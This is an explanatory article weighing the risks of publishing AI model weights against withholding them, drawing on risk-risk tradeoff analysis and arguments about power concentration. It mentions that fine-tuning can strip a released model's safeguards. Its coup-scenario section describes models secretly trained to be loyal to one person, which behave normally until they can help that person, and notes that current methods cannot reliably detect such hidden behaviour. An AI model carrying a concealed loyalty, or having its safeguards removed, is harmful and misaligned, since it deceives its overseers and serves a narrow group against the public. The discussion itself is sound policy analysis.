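# Risk–risk tradeoffs between releasing and withholding AI model weights

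## What releasing and withholding model weights mean

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consist mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. A model's developer must decide who else may have a copy. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Others keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. Publishing is risky because criminals can download the weights as easily as scientists can. Keeping them private carries other risks, including concentrated power and weaker outside scrutiny. Policy analysts call this kind of choice a risk–risk tradeoff, because lowering one risk raises others.

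### What a copy of the weights allows

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, the developer's computers gradually adjust these numbers until the model does well at its task. A language model's first task is to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019. Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

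Training a model, which means finding good values for its weights, is expensive: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and someone who has the file and the machines to run it has most of what the developer paid for in training. The cost of running a model falls in between. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, even with its weights stored at reduced precision. Some small models run on a personal computer.

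Someone who has a model's weights can do things that a customer of a hosted model (one that runs on its provider's servers) cannot do, or can do only as far as the provider permits. For example, they can run the model in private. A hospital can use it on patient records without sending them to another company. This privacy also lets a fraudster use the model without a provider seeing the requests.

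People who have a model's weights can also retrain it. Fine-tuning, or continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, can adapt a general model to a minority language or to medical notes at a small fraction of the original cost. A hosted model normally returns only its outputs, but researchers with the weights can trace the calculations that produce them. Some interpretability and safety research depends on this.

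Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep that copy permanently. A provider, by contrast, can retire a hosted model or change it without notice. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that some research can no longer be reproduced because the closed models it used have been retired.

Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, so "open-weight" describes these models better than the more common "open source". A researcher who wants to know whether a model amplifies the biases in its training data needs that data as well as the weights.

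### Three arrangements, and what withholding withholds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access that developers can give to a model. Three arrangements matter most for weighing risks.

| Arrangement | Who can use the model | Where it runs | What the developer can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, or with an account at a firm that hosts a copy | Any machine | Publish a new version, but not alter or recall existing copies |
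| Hosted access | Any customer who accepts the provider's rules | The provider's servers | Monitor, limit, change or end the use |
| Restricted access | Organisations that the developer has chosen | The provider's servers | The same, and also decide who joins |

A developer can release one model in stages. The Chinese developer Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3, then opened a paid interface to customers, and finally published the weights. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, so it is partly the developer's description of its own conduct.

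A developer can withhold a model's weights and still let people use the model. Millions of people use ChatGPT without having its weights. Overlooking this distinction leads to errors in many arguments both for and against releasing weights.

Keeping weights private does not by itself keep a dangerous capability away from criminals, because they can still become customers of a hosted model. The provider can hinder them by training the model to refuse, filtering, monitoring use, and closing accounts. These controls can provide a lot of protection, but only if they work well. Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can use it to override a hosted model's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that closed releases are inherently safer.

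The opposite claim, that withholding deprives small firms and poor countries of AI, has the same flaw. Hosted access can reach them, often for less than the cost of their own chips. Solaiman and colleagues make a related distinction between release and access: a published model that no local university can afford to run may be less useful there than a closed one with a cheap interface. People with hosted access can't alter, examine or keep the model, and that loss of control may or may not be serious. Only restricted access prevents most people from using the model. Both claims apply much more directly in that case, at least until someone else offers a comparable model.

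### Why a release is permanent

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot delete their copies. Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards this as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. Determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. The provider of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

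*Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models have "no undo button". A developer who withholds weights today can still publish them next year, so waiting has some value, though how much depends on what is lost by waiting. No company can take an open model away from criminals or from legitimate users such as hospitals, and many users want that permanence.

Withheld weights are only as secure as the developer's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Theft would make a withheld model almost an open one, and the thieves would have no reputation to protect.

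A developer that releases a model's weights also loses control over its safeguards. A hosted model usually has two layers of safeguards. The first is training that makes the model refuse certain requests. The second is run by the provider, which filters requests and answers on its servers and can have staff investigate suspicious accounts. People who download the weights get only the first layer. Further training can undo it, and current methods for making refusals stick remain unreliable. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning for innocent purposes can weaken safeguards by accident. They also observe that a skilled team needs to remove a model's safeguards only once, because it can then pass the altered version on to people with no skill.

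Safety work on open models can still be useful. A developer can filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that filtering resists harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, although it may also remove some useful abilities. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from giving the model the missing information along with a question. The size of the largest open models happens to provide further protection, because few wrongdoers can afford the computers needed to retrain them.

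### Marginal risk, and the risks on the other side

A published model may help someone cause harm that they could have caused without it. Much of the debate is therefore about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to the risk from existing models and other tools.

People used Photoshop to fake sexual pictures of others without their consent long before AI image generators existed. Kapoor and colleagues compared open image models with that baseline and judged the marginal risk to be considerable, because users can tune the models to depict a specific person and no longer need editing skill to make the pictures. If the models had offered only what a novice could already do in Photoshop, the marginal risk would have been close to zero, however harmful the pictures were.

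Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. One more image model of the same quality would add little to this harm, since the earlier models are still in circulation. That reasoning can mislead if developers repeat it at every release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even when each looked acceptable at the time. Marginal risk also covers only one side of the decision. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not count the opportunity cost of *not* releasing a model.

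A fuller account needs names for the risks on both sides. The target risk, the one that a measure exists to reduce, is in the case of withholding mainly misuse: people employing a model without supervision for fraud, cyberattacks, weapons or abuse. Countervailing risks are those that the measure itself creates or increases, and withholding has four main ones:

- Power may concentrate in the few companies that decide what the strongest models will do, and for whom.
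- Users may come to depend on a handful of providers, any of which can change a model or cut them off.
- Many products may rest on the same model, a condition known as monoculture, so that a single flaw makes them fail together.
- Outside researchers may find fewer faults, because they can examine the model only through an interface that its developer controls.

None of the four follows automatically from withholding weights, and open release does not eliminate them. For example, many products can rely on the same open model, too.

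### GPT-2 and LLaMA

The modern argument about releasing weights goes back at least to February 2019. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could write passages that seemed almost human. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model for fear of misleading news articles, impersonation and spam, and it published a much smaller version instead. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was right. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction from researchers in the field, including the charge that OpenAI was only after publicity.

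OpenAI then adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and leaving time after each to see how people used it. The first version had 124 million parameters. One with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August, by which time OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model in November.

OpenAI justified that last step with marginal-risk reasoning, though it did not use the term. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI considered the difference small. It also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while conceding that it could not know of every threat. Supporters of release and supporters of withholding can both cite this outcome. The caution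 may have been needless, or it may have given people time to prepare. Nine months without visible misuse is not enough to establish which, particularly as the strongest version stayed private for nearly all of that time.

In February 2023, Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within days, someone had put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak. Meta had selected its users, as a developer does under restricted access, but each of them had a copy of the weights, so access could stay restricted only as long as none of them shared it.

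That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk and whether it had considered giving researchers hosted access instead. They predicted that spammers and cybercriminals would adopt the model. The uses they could cite by then were fairly tame, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, though four months is a short time to judge. In the same letter, they warned that centralising AI could stifle competition and entrench the largest technology firms, but they did not weigh these risks against those of release.

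Since then, releases of capable open models have become routine. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, and OpenAI released its first open weights since GPT-2 that August. Chinese developers led the open-weight field for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in July that Kimi K3 ranked third in tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind two closed American models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that leading open models now trail the best closed ones by only several months.

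Both American and Chinese companies release open models. In October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open, a model for programming and other long tasks that runs on two Apple desktop computers, as News' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reported. Meta had unveiled two closed models three days earlier. By late November Moonshot had published the full weights of K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) described it as the largest open model in the world.

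## How the analysis of risk against risk works

The method for weighing one risk against another comes from health and environmental policy. Graham and Wiener described it most fully in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book that compares the side effects of regulation with those of medicine. They ask anyone planning a measure to reduce one risk to estimate the other risks it will create, and then choose the option that reduces overall risk.

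*What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the book, describes two case studies with opposite results. Eating more fish exposes people to toxic chemicals that can cause cancer, but that risk is tiny compared with the protection a lower-fat diet gives against heart disease. Putting less chlorine in drinking water would lower a cancer risk, but the extra waterborne disease would probably outweigh the gain. A countervailing risk can be real but too small to change a decision, so identifying one settles little until someone estimates its size.

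Graham and Wiener had in mind measures whose stated purpose is to reduce a risk. AI companies often withhold weights for a commercial reason as well, because they sell access to the model. The motive doesn't affect the comparison of risks, since a hospital that loses access to a model is harmed just as much when the provider meant well.

### Four kinds of countervailing risk

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new harm is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. Rascoff and Revesz (2002), two legal scholars who criticised the method in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, discuss cases that fit each of the four combinations.

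| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | *Risk offset.* A ban on cyclamate sweeteners, for fear of cancer, led consumers to saccharin, which studies then also linked to cancer. | *Risk transfer.* Recycling lead batteries moves lead poisoning towards the workers and neighbours of a smelter. |
| **Different kind of harm** | *Risk substitution.* Less chlorine in water means fewer cancers but more infections. | *Risk transformation.* Fuel-economy rules cut pollution for everyone who breathes, but expose people in smaller cars to worse crashes. |

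Applying this to model weights takes some judgement, because misuse has many kinds of victim. Suppose the target risk is fraud, cyberattacks and similar harm to the public.

Weaker outside scrutiny then works mainly as an offset. If outside researchers miss a gap in a hosted model's safeguards, criminals may find it and use the model for the fraud that withholding should have prevented. Concentrated power is closer to a substitution, since the public suffers less crime but a few companies decide what the strongest models will do. For people whose governments have no authority over those companies, it is closer to a transformation.

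Withholding a model's weights to reduce fraud can leave customers dependent on its provider. This is a risk transformation, in which one risk is replaced by a different kind of risk to different people. Price rises and sudden withdrawals hurt the customers who built their work on the model, and most victims of fraud are other people.

Monoculture is harder to classify because the category depends on how the shared model fails. If many products give wrong answers on the same day, their users suffer an accident, which is a different harm to different people. If an attacker exploits a flaw the products share, the users suffer a cyberattack, and the risk has moved from one group to another. Restricted access can also transfer risk, because the chosen organisations may defend themselves so well that attackers turn to those left out.

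These distinctions affect how an analyst can compare the risks. An offset is the simplest case, because the analyst can subtract frauds caused from frauds prevented. A substitution requires comparing unlike harms. Transfers and transformations add a question of fairness, since total harm can fall while some people end up worse off. Graham and Wiener also thought that decision-makers tend to neglect risks to people who have no voice in the decision. Rascoff and Revesz add that agencies with a narrow task easily miss harms of a different kind. A company's misuse team may well miss such harms too, if nobody on it is responsible for finding out how many hospitals rely on the model.

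Rascoff and Revesz prefer to sort countervailing risks by how directly they follow from the measure. Removing asbestos immediately releases fibres into the air. Child-resistant caps on medicine bottles increase the risk of poisoning only if parents respond by leaving the bottles within reach, which Rascoff and Revesz call a lulling effect. Withholding weights leads fairly directly to a loss of scrutiny. Harm from concentrated power is less direct, because customers must lack good alternatives, the provider must gain power from that, and it must then use the power badly. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. Withholding could also have a lulling effect if governments take private weights as proof that criminals cannot use the model.

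### Adding up the two sides

Sorting the risks leaves open which side is larger. For that, an analyst needs a sum:

*net effect of withholding = target risk avoided + ancillary benefits − countervailing risks*

A positive result favours withholding. Ancillary benefits are reductions in other risks that withholding causes incidentally. Each of the three terms is the difference in outcomes between publishing the weights and withholding them. For example, the misuse that withholding avoids is the misuse that would happen after publication minus the misuse that would happen without it.

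An analyst has to estimate all three terms against the same pair of futures, or counterfactual. An analyst can easily get this wrong by estimating misuse on the realistic assumption that other developers will keep publishing models, and then estimating the countervailing risks as if no other developer would.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model would add 100 units of misuse harm and remove 50 units of countervailing harm, with ancillary benefits set at zero for now. If no one else will publish an equivalent model, withholding avoids 100 units of harm and causes 50, for a net reduction of 50 units.

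Now suppose there is a 60% chance that someone else will publish an equivalent model even if this developer withholds. In that case criminals, hospitals and researchers will all get an open model whatever the developer does, so withholding neither prevents misuse nor causes countervailing harm. The decision matters only in the other 40% of cases, which reduces the expected misuse avoided to 40 units (0.4 × 100) and the expected countervailing harm to 20 (0.4 × 50). Withholding is still the better choice, with an expected net benefit of 20 units.

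A natural argument for release is that criminals will get a similar model anyway. An analyst who accepts this and lowers the harm from release to 40 units, but still counts the full 50 units of countervailing harm from withholding, will conclude that release is better. That conclusion holds only if a similar open model is available to criminals and nobody else. The opposite mistake, discounting only the countervailing harm, makes withholding look far better than it is.

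| Calculation (invented numbers) | Misuse avoided by withholding | Countervailing harm from withholding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equivalent model will appear | 100 | 50 | Withholding ahead by 50 |
| 60% chance of one, applied to both sides | 40 | 20 | Withholding ahead by 20 |
| 60% chance, applied to misuse only | 40 | 50 | Release ahead by 10 (wrong) |
| 60% chance, applied to countervailing harm only | 100 | 20 | Withholding ahead by 80 (wrong) |

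If *M* is the misuse that release would add, *C* is the countervailing harm it would remove, and *p* is the chance of an equivalent open model, then the correct estimate of the net harm from release is (1 − *p*)(*M* − *C*). The factor (1 − *p*) can shrink a positive result to zero, if an equivalent model is certain, but can't turn it negative. The one-sided version, (1 − *p*)*M* − *C*, discounts only the misuse and becomes negative once *p* passes 1 − *C*/*M*, which is 50% in this example. A high chance of other releases is therefore a reason to think that one developer's decision matters less, but it isn't, on its own, a reason to publish.

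Sometimes the two sides should shrink by different amounts. Criminals will probably use any capable model, while a hospital or a government office may refuse one from a developer or country it distrusts. Suppose the other model would give criminals everything they want but relieve only a fifth of the countervailing harm. Then 40 of the 50 units remain even when that model appears, and the expected countervailing harm is 44 units (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 40). This exceeds the 40 units of expected harm from release, so release is the better choice. If the other model relieved half of the countervailing harm, the expected figure would be 35 units and withholding would be better. The break-even point is one third. An unequal discount can be legitimate, but the analyst has to show why the substitute would serve one group better than the other.

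Timing matters in a similar way. If the leading open models trail the best closed ones by several months, as the Singapore Consensus estimated, an equivalent open model is likely to arrive eventually, and the decision mostly affects the months before it does. This reduces both the risk of releasing and the risk of withholding, but not necessarily equally, since the first months of a new capability may be the most dangerous if banks and software companies have not yet prepared for it.

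Using invented units also avoids the hardest step in a real assessment, which is putting unlike harms on one scale. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, notes that risks differ in probability, severity, timing and fairness, among other ways. Esty reports a worry among environmentalists that formal analysis would undervalue whatever is hard to price, such as a beautiful view. Concentrated power and a small chance of a catastrophic attack are also hard to price. Esty answers that people who refuse to compare risks openly still trade them off, but do so without noticing. That is a good reason to compare risks, but not to trust a single total. Where the harms have no common unit, an analyst can at least list them side by side and say how large one would have to be to outweigh another.

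### The benefits that analysts overlook

The example set ancillary benefits at zero for simplicity. Rascoff and Revesz object that users of the method do the same in real analyses. In the leading academic work, court opinions and proposed laws of the time, they found attention to the new risks a regulation would create but almost none to the other risks it would incidentally reduce. Counting only the harmful side effects makes a regulation look worse than it is.

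Good side effects are fairly common. American limits on carbon monoxide from cars were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. People took aspirin for pain and fever long before doctors prescribed it to prevent heart attacks. Rascoff and Revesz blame the method's history for the neglect of such benefits. Opponents of regulation promoted the method in the 1980s and 1990s, and later users across the political spectrum adopted it without correcting the omission. They also suggest that harmful side effects may be easier to notice. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, left the world's markets in 1961, but American regulators did not approve it for a complication of leprosy until 1998.

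Neglected ancillary benefits can be large. In *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2020) studied all the economically significant rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued under the Clean Air Act from 1997 to 2016, and found that ancillary benefits, which they call co-benefits, made up a significant share of the benefits that had a money value. Air pollution is a favourable case, because a change that cuts one pollutant often cuts others. The finding therefore doesn't show that ancillary benefits are large for decisions about model weights, but analysts can't assume they are zero.

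This bias works against regulation in environmental policy and against withholding in the debate over weights, at least when the analyst treats withholding as the measure. The analyst could equally treat release as a measure against concentrated power. Misuse would then be the countervailing risk, and the analyst might overlook other benefits of release, such as letting a hospital keep its patient records in-house. Because the choice is the same in both cases, a complete analysis gives the same answer whichever option the analyst treats as the measure.

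A fair analysis of withholding has to count its ancillary benefits, such as slowing the spread of techniques to rivals. Published weights reveal much about how a model is built, and they give a competing laboratory or a foreign military a finished system to improve. Rivals can learn less from a hosted model's answers. The delay may give governments and safety researchers time to prepare. It is most valuable when the model is well ahead of any that are already open, and withholding a middling model probably delays rivals very little.

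Slower spread also counts as a harm of withholding weights, because it helps keep power in a few hands. It can be both a benefit and a harm, since slowing a military rival and weakening a commercial competitor are different consequences. It would be a mistake to count only one of them or to assume that they cancel out.

Withholding can prevent accidents as well as misuse. For example, a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service can test whether a customer's innocent changes have weakened the model's safeguards. A provider that monitors its model may also spot a new type of fraud early and warn banks, which protects people even from criminals who use other tools. (Any misuse of its own model that it stops belongs under the target risk, and counting it here as well would count it twice.)

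Modest ancillary benefits can decide a close case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that withholding avoids 70 units of misuse but causes 80 units of countervailing harm, so release looks better by 10. If withholding also brings 15 units of ancillary benefits, withholding becomes better by 5. The chance of an equivalent open model reduces these benefits too, since that model would spread its own techniques.

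### How defenders of the method reply

In their book, Graham and Wiener do mention ancillary benefits, which they call "coincident risk reductions", but they predict that these will be rarer than countervailing risks. Their argument comes from public choice theory, which explains official decisions by the incentives of the people who make them and lobby for them. Organised groups press officials to move risks away from themselves, and the risks often fall on people who take no part in the discussion. No comparable pressure produces ancillary benefits. Officials who foresee such a benefit will seek support from the people who would gain, or narrow the measure so that nobody gains without supporting it.

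Rascoff and Revesz answer each step. Missing voices can explain only risks that move to other people, which are two of the four types in Graham and Wiener's table. Lobbyists have good reason to favour measures with ancillary benefits, because everyone who gains is a possible ally. Officials often can't trim such benefits and have little reason to try. These replies are persuasive, but they rest on reasoning and examples rather than a count of how often each kind of side effect occurs.

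The point about missing voices applies to part of the debate over weights. Neither a clinic in a poor country nor the future victim of a fraud is represented when an American company decides to keep a model private, so decision-makers can overlook both the people harmed by withholding and the people harmed by release.

Wiener gave a simpler reply in 2020: the 1995 book already asked analysts to count co-benefits as well as countervailing harms, and the real fault is leaving out relevant effects, whichever side that favours. This settles what the method requires, but it is a weaker answer to Rascoff and Revesz's complaint about practice, because the judges and scholars they criticised had applied the method without counting co-benefits.

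An analysis can't count every effect, because effects have effects of their own. Wiener suggests investigating an effect only while the likely improvement in the decision is worth the cost and delay. An analysis of model weights should also trace the effects of releasing and withholding them equally far. If an analyst traces misuse from a convincing scam message to the victim's lost savings, they should also trace the withdrawal of a model that a clinic depends on to the clinic's broken software and the patients who have to wait.

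Wiener also urges analysts to look for "risk-superior moves", options that reduce several risks together. Car airbags once saved adults but killed children. Putting children in the rear seat and designing airbags that adjust to the occupant reduced both dangers. A developer that wants to publish weights could filter its training data, which lowers the risk of misuse while still letting users have their own copies. One that wants to keep its weights private could give outside researchers much deeper access than ordinary customers have. Neither option removes the tradeoff completely. For example, better access for researchers would not help a hospital that is worried about losing its provider.

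## Power concentration: the arguments on both sides

Concentrated power is probably the hardest of the countervailing risks to estimate. Banks can count their losses from fraud, but nobody has yet documented a company or government using a private AI model to seize control of a country. Arguments about this risk are therefore based mostly on economic models, analogies with older technologies, and scenarios.

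### How withholding could concentrate power

A company that hosts a model decides what the model will do and for whom. It can train the model to refuse some requests, and it can offer one customer abilities that it denies to another. If a provider stops its model from analysing leaked government documents, a newspaper that relies on the model must accept the rule or find another model. Every provider of a hosted service has this kind of control, so the argument does not depend on predictions about future technology. The provider's power does depend on what alternatives customers have, and it gains very little if four competitors would accept the work.

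Open weights are a fairly good remedy for this problem. The newspaper can run an open model on its own machines and retrain it if it refuses. The model only has to be good enough to read the documents, so it doesn't matter much if better ones exist. But the remedy works only for people who can afford to run a model or can find a firm that will host one under looser rules, and most people will probably keep using whatever assistant comes with their phone.

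A developer can also reserve its strongest model for itself or for one government. The developer could use the model to trade on financial markets or to design the next model months before anyone else had anything similar. Withholding the weights makes such exclusive use possible but not inevitable, since a company can still sell hosted access to the model its own staff use.

A developer that keeps its model private and has no close rival can charge well above its costs. It can spend the excess, which economists call a rent, on more chips to train a better model and keep its lead. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) connects such rents with the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that a temporary monopoly raises prices today but gives companies a reason to invent. Breaking this cycle could therefore slow research as well as spread power.

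Publishing weights might not break the cycle, because faster imitation could leave fewer companies developing the most advanced models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model costs $600 million to develop and earns a profit only until an equally good open model appears. The developer must earn $100 million a month to recover its costs if that takes six months, and $200 million a month if it takes three. A company with hundreds of millions of customers may manage this when a smaller one cannot. Release can therefore increase or decrease market concentration, depending on whether it takes more business from the largest companies or from their smaller closed rivals.

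The release of an open model does not necessarily wipe out the profits of closed-model developers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that the use of open models rose sharply after the releases of DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, but so did the use of closed ones. Open models gained market share because their use grew faster, but the whole market was expanding quickly enough for the use of closed models to grow too.

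Concentration can also return among open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used downloads as a rough measure of adoption and calculated statistics including the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is the sum of squared market shares, so ten developers with 10% each score 1,000 and a single developer with 100% scores 10,000. The paper found that power had spread to community developers and unaffiliated users, and more recently to Chinese companies. It suggested that DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's model family, might be starting a new consolidation.

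A large share of downloads gives a developer such as DeepSeek less power than the same share of hosted customers would, because the developer can't switch off copies that people already have. The developer still influences how those copies behave, at least until their users retrain them.

### The scenario of an AI-enabled coup

Seizing power illegally has always required many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that sufficiently capable AI systems could remove this check by doing the helpers' work.

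"AI-Enabled Coups" (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could order the armed forces to use AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. An insider at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until it had a chance to help that person. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems and use huge numbers of copies to work on strategy, hacking and new weapons.

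This scenario depends on AI becoming able to replace most of the people a coup now requires, and on the plotters being far enough ahead that others cannot use AI to stop them.

Davidson and colleagues advise developers to share their systems' capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has sole access. They also advise strong security against theft and tampering, and want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier. A developer could follow this advice without publishing any weights. For example, it could give a parliament and the courts hosted access to the same model that the president's staff use.

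Publishing the weights would do more to counter exclusive access, provided that the developer published its best model early enough. Open models have usually lagged behind closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the best open models to be four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. A six-month delay would matter little if plotters needed several years to turn a technical lead into political control, but it could be decisive if AI systems were speeding up AI research so much that the lead grew every month. The institute can also compare only the models it knows about, and people planning a coup would have good reason to hide theirs.

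Publishing weights helps only partially against secret loyalties. Outsiders can examine the model for hidden behaviour, but they have no method that reliably finds it. Davidson and colleagues recommend inspecting the training data and code too, but most developers of open models withhold both. A dishonest company could also publish a clean model and supply the army with a different one, so release would protect the public only if someone could confirm that the army's model was the published one.

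Open weights increase the danger from openly loyal systems. A general who has no AI company can download a model and retrain it to obey him. With a hosted model, he would need the provider's cooperation, and the provider could refuse or close his account.

### What open weights leave in place

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West (2024) make the best-known case against relying on openness, in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accept that open models allow more inspection and reuse, but argue that openness alone doesn't loosen the largest companies' hold on the industry, because these companies still control computing power, data and routes to customers. They base this argument on how the industry works today rather than on scenarios about future AI.

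How much work an organisation can get from AI depends roughly on how good its model is and how many copies its chips can run. Suppose a large company has 1,000 times as many chips as a university, and its model is twice as productive as the best open one, which the university uses. The company can then do 2,000 times as much work. If it publishes its model, the university can use that model too, but the company can still do 1,000 times as much work because it has more chips.

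Whether the remaining gap matters depends on what the university, or anyone else, wants to do. In a race to build the next model, or in a long cyber conflict, the side with far more copies has a large advantage. But a newspaper checking a government contract needs only enough computing power to run the model on that contract. Release therefore does more to help people watch and criticise the powerful than to compete with them.

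Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* draws an analogy with older software. Google gave away the Android operating system, which now runs about 67% of the world's mobile phones, and makes its money from the search engine and app store that come with it. Kubernetes, a free tool for running software across many machines, helped cloud companies sell their services. Armilla concludes that open source makes one layer of an industry cheap and moves the profit to the layer next to it. This is a weak source, a company blog with a handful of chosen examples, but Bostrom similarly argues that the inventor of an idea can profit from owning something that the idea makes more valuable.

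The chip company Nvidia, for example, publishes the weights of its Nemotron models and, for some of them, the training data and recipes, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Anyone who runs these models needs chips, which Nvidia sells. The same paper found that demand for computing power didn't fall after the releases of R1 and Kimi K3. If cheap models increase the demand for chips, some of the power that model developers lose will go to chip makers and cloud companies.

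On the other side, the number of model developers has grown. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 the number of open-model developers has increased faster than the number of closed-model developers, and that the performance gap between open and closed models has shrunk. Widder and colleagues could reply that all these developers still have to buy or rent chips from a few suppliers. Both points can be true, since customers can choose among many models and still depend on a few suppliers to run them.

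### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Bostrom examined openness before large language models existed, so he wrote about publishing source code and research rather than trained weights. He reasoned through what would happen as developers approached superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He called his conclusions tentative.

He argues that openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. If all developers know the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Companies and governments in many countries own computers, and anyone with money can buy more, whereas one laboratory might discover a crucial algorithm by luck. Openness would therefore tend to give influence to those who are already rich and powerful. People who trust existing governments more than they trust an AI company may prefer that.

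The result can reverse if ideas are scarcer than chips. A large laboratory has a more than proportional advantage when each laboratory must make every discovery itself, but sharing removes that extra advantage because the winner needs only to add the last discovery. Bostrom gives no formula, so the numbers and the square in this example are invented. Suppose one laboratory has 100 researchers and ten others have 10 each. If the chance of winning rises with the square of a laboratory's size when discoveries are secret, the large one has a 91% chance. If the chance is proportional to size when discoveries are shared, it has a 50% chance, and the small laboratories split the rest. Openness would then weaken the largest laboratory but make it more likely that some small, unknown group wins everything.

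Unlike publishing code, publishing weights gives away the result of training as well as the method, so the recipient needs only enough computing power to run the model. This spreads present abilities more widely than anything Bostrom considered. Weights without the code and data reveal less about how to train the next model, so releasing them alone does less to spread the ability to take the lead.

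Bostrom worried mainly that openness would narrow the gap between competitors. He imagines a developer whose system is otherwise finished but needs six more months of safety work. A developer that is a year ahead could do this work and keep its lead, but one that is a month ahead would lose its lead to someone less careful. Open models that trail the leader by four to seven months could add to the pressure to cut short or skip safety work. But rival closed companies may be even closer behind, in which case publishing weights would change little.

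He also distinguishes between a small group capturing the future and what he calls a singleton, in which the world can settle its most important conflicts through a single decision-making body. That body could be democratic. Openness makes both outcomes less likely, but someone might fear the first and want the second.

The case for coordination is that some technologies may make attack much easier than defence. If *n* independent groups each have a chance *q* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. With *q* at 0.1%, five groups give a yearly chance of about 0.5%, and 1,000 groups give about 63%. This calculation favours concentration because it assumes that a group with no rivals is no more likely to cause a catastrophe than any other. A government that nobody can resist may be much more likely to abuse its position.

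Bostrom thought that, for someone mainly concerned with existential risk, the political effects of openness were negative overall. This judgement depends heavily on how one compares a careless race with a tyranny, and he had no data on either.

He also noticed that although published weights are permanent, a developer can stop publishing new ones whenever it likes. It has therefore not committed itself to sharing the most advanced systems, which matter most for power. Meta already keeps some of its new models closed while publishing others. For release to prevent a future monopoly, developers would have to keep publishing as their models became more valuable and more dangerous, which is when they would have the strongest reasons to stop.

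### Authoritarian states and well-equipped attackers

Releasing a model's weights gives power to everyone who can use the model, including people whom others would rather not strengthen. Bostrom mentions that oppressive governments could use AI to find political dissidents. If a security service and a dissident download the same model, the security service will usually be able to do more with it, because it has large computers and years of records on its citizens, while the dissident may have only a laptop. A well-funded criminal group has a similar advantage over a lone fraudster, because only the group can afford to retrain a large model.

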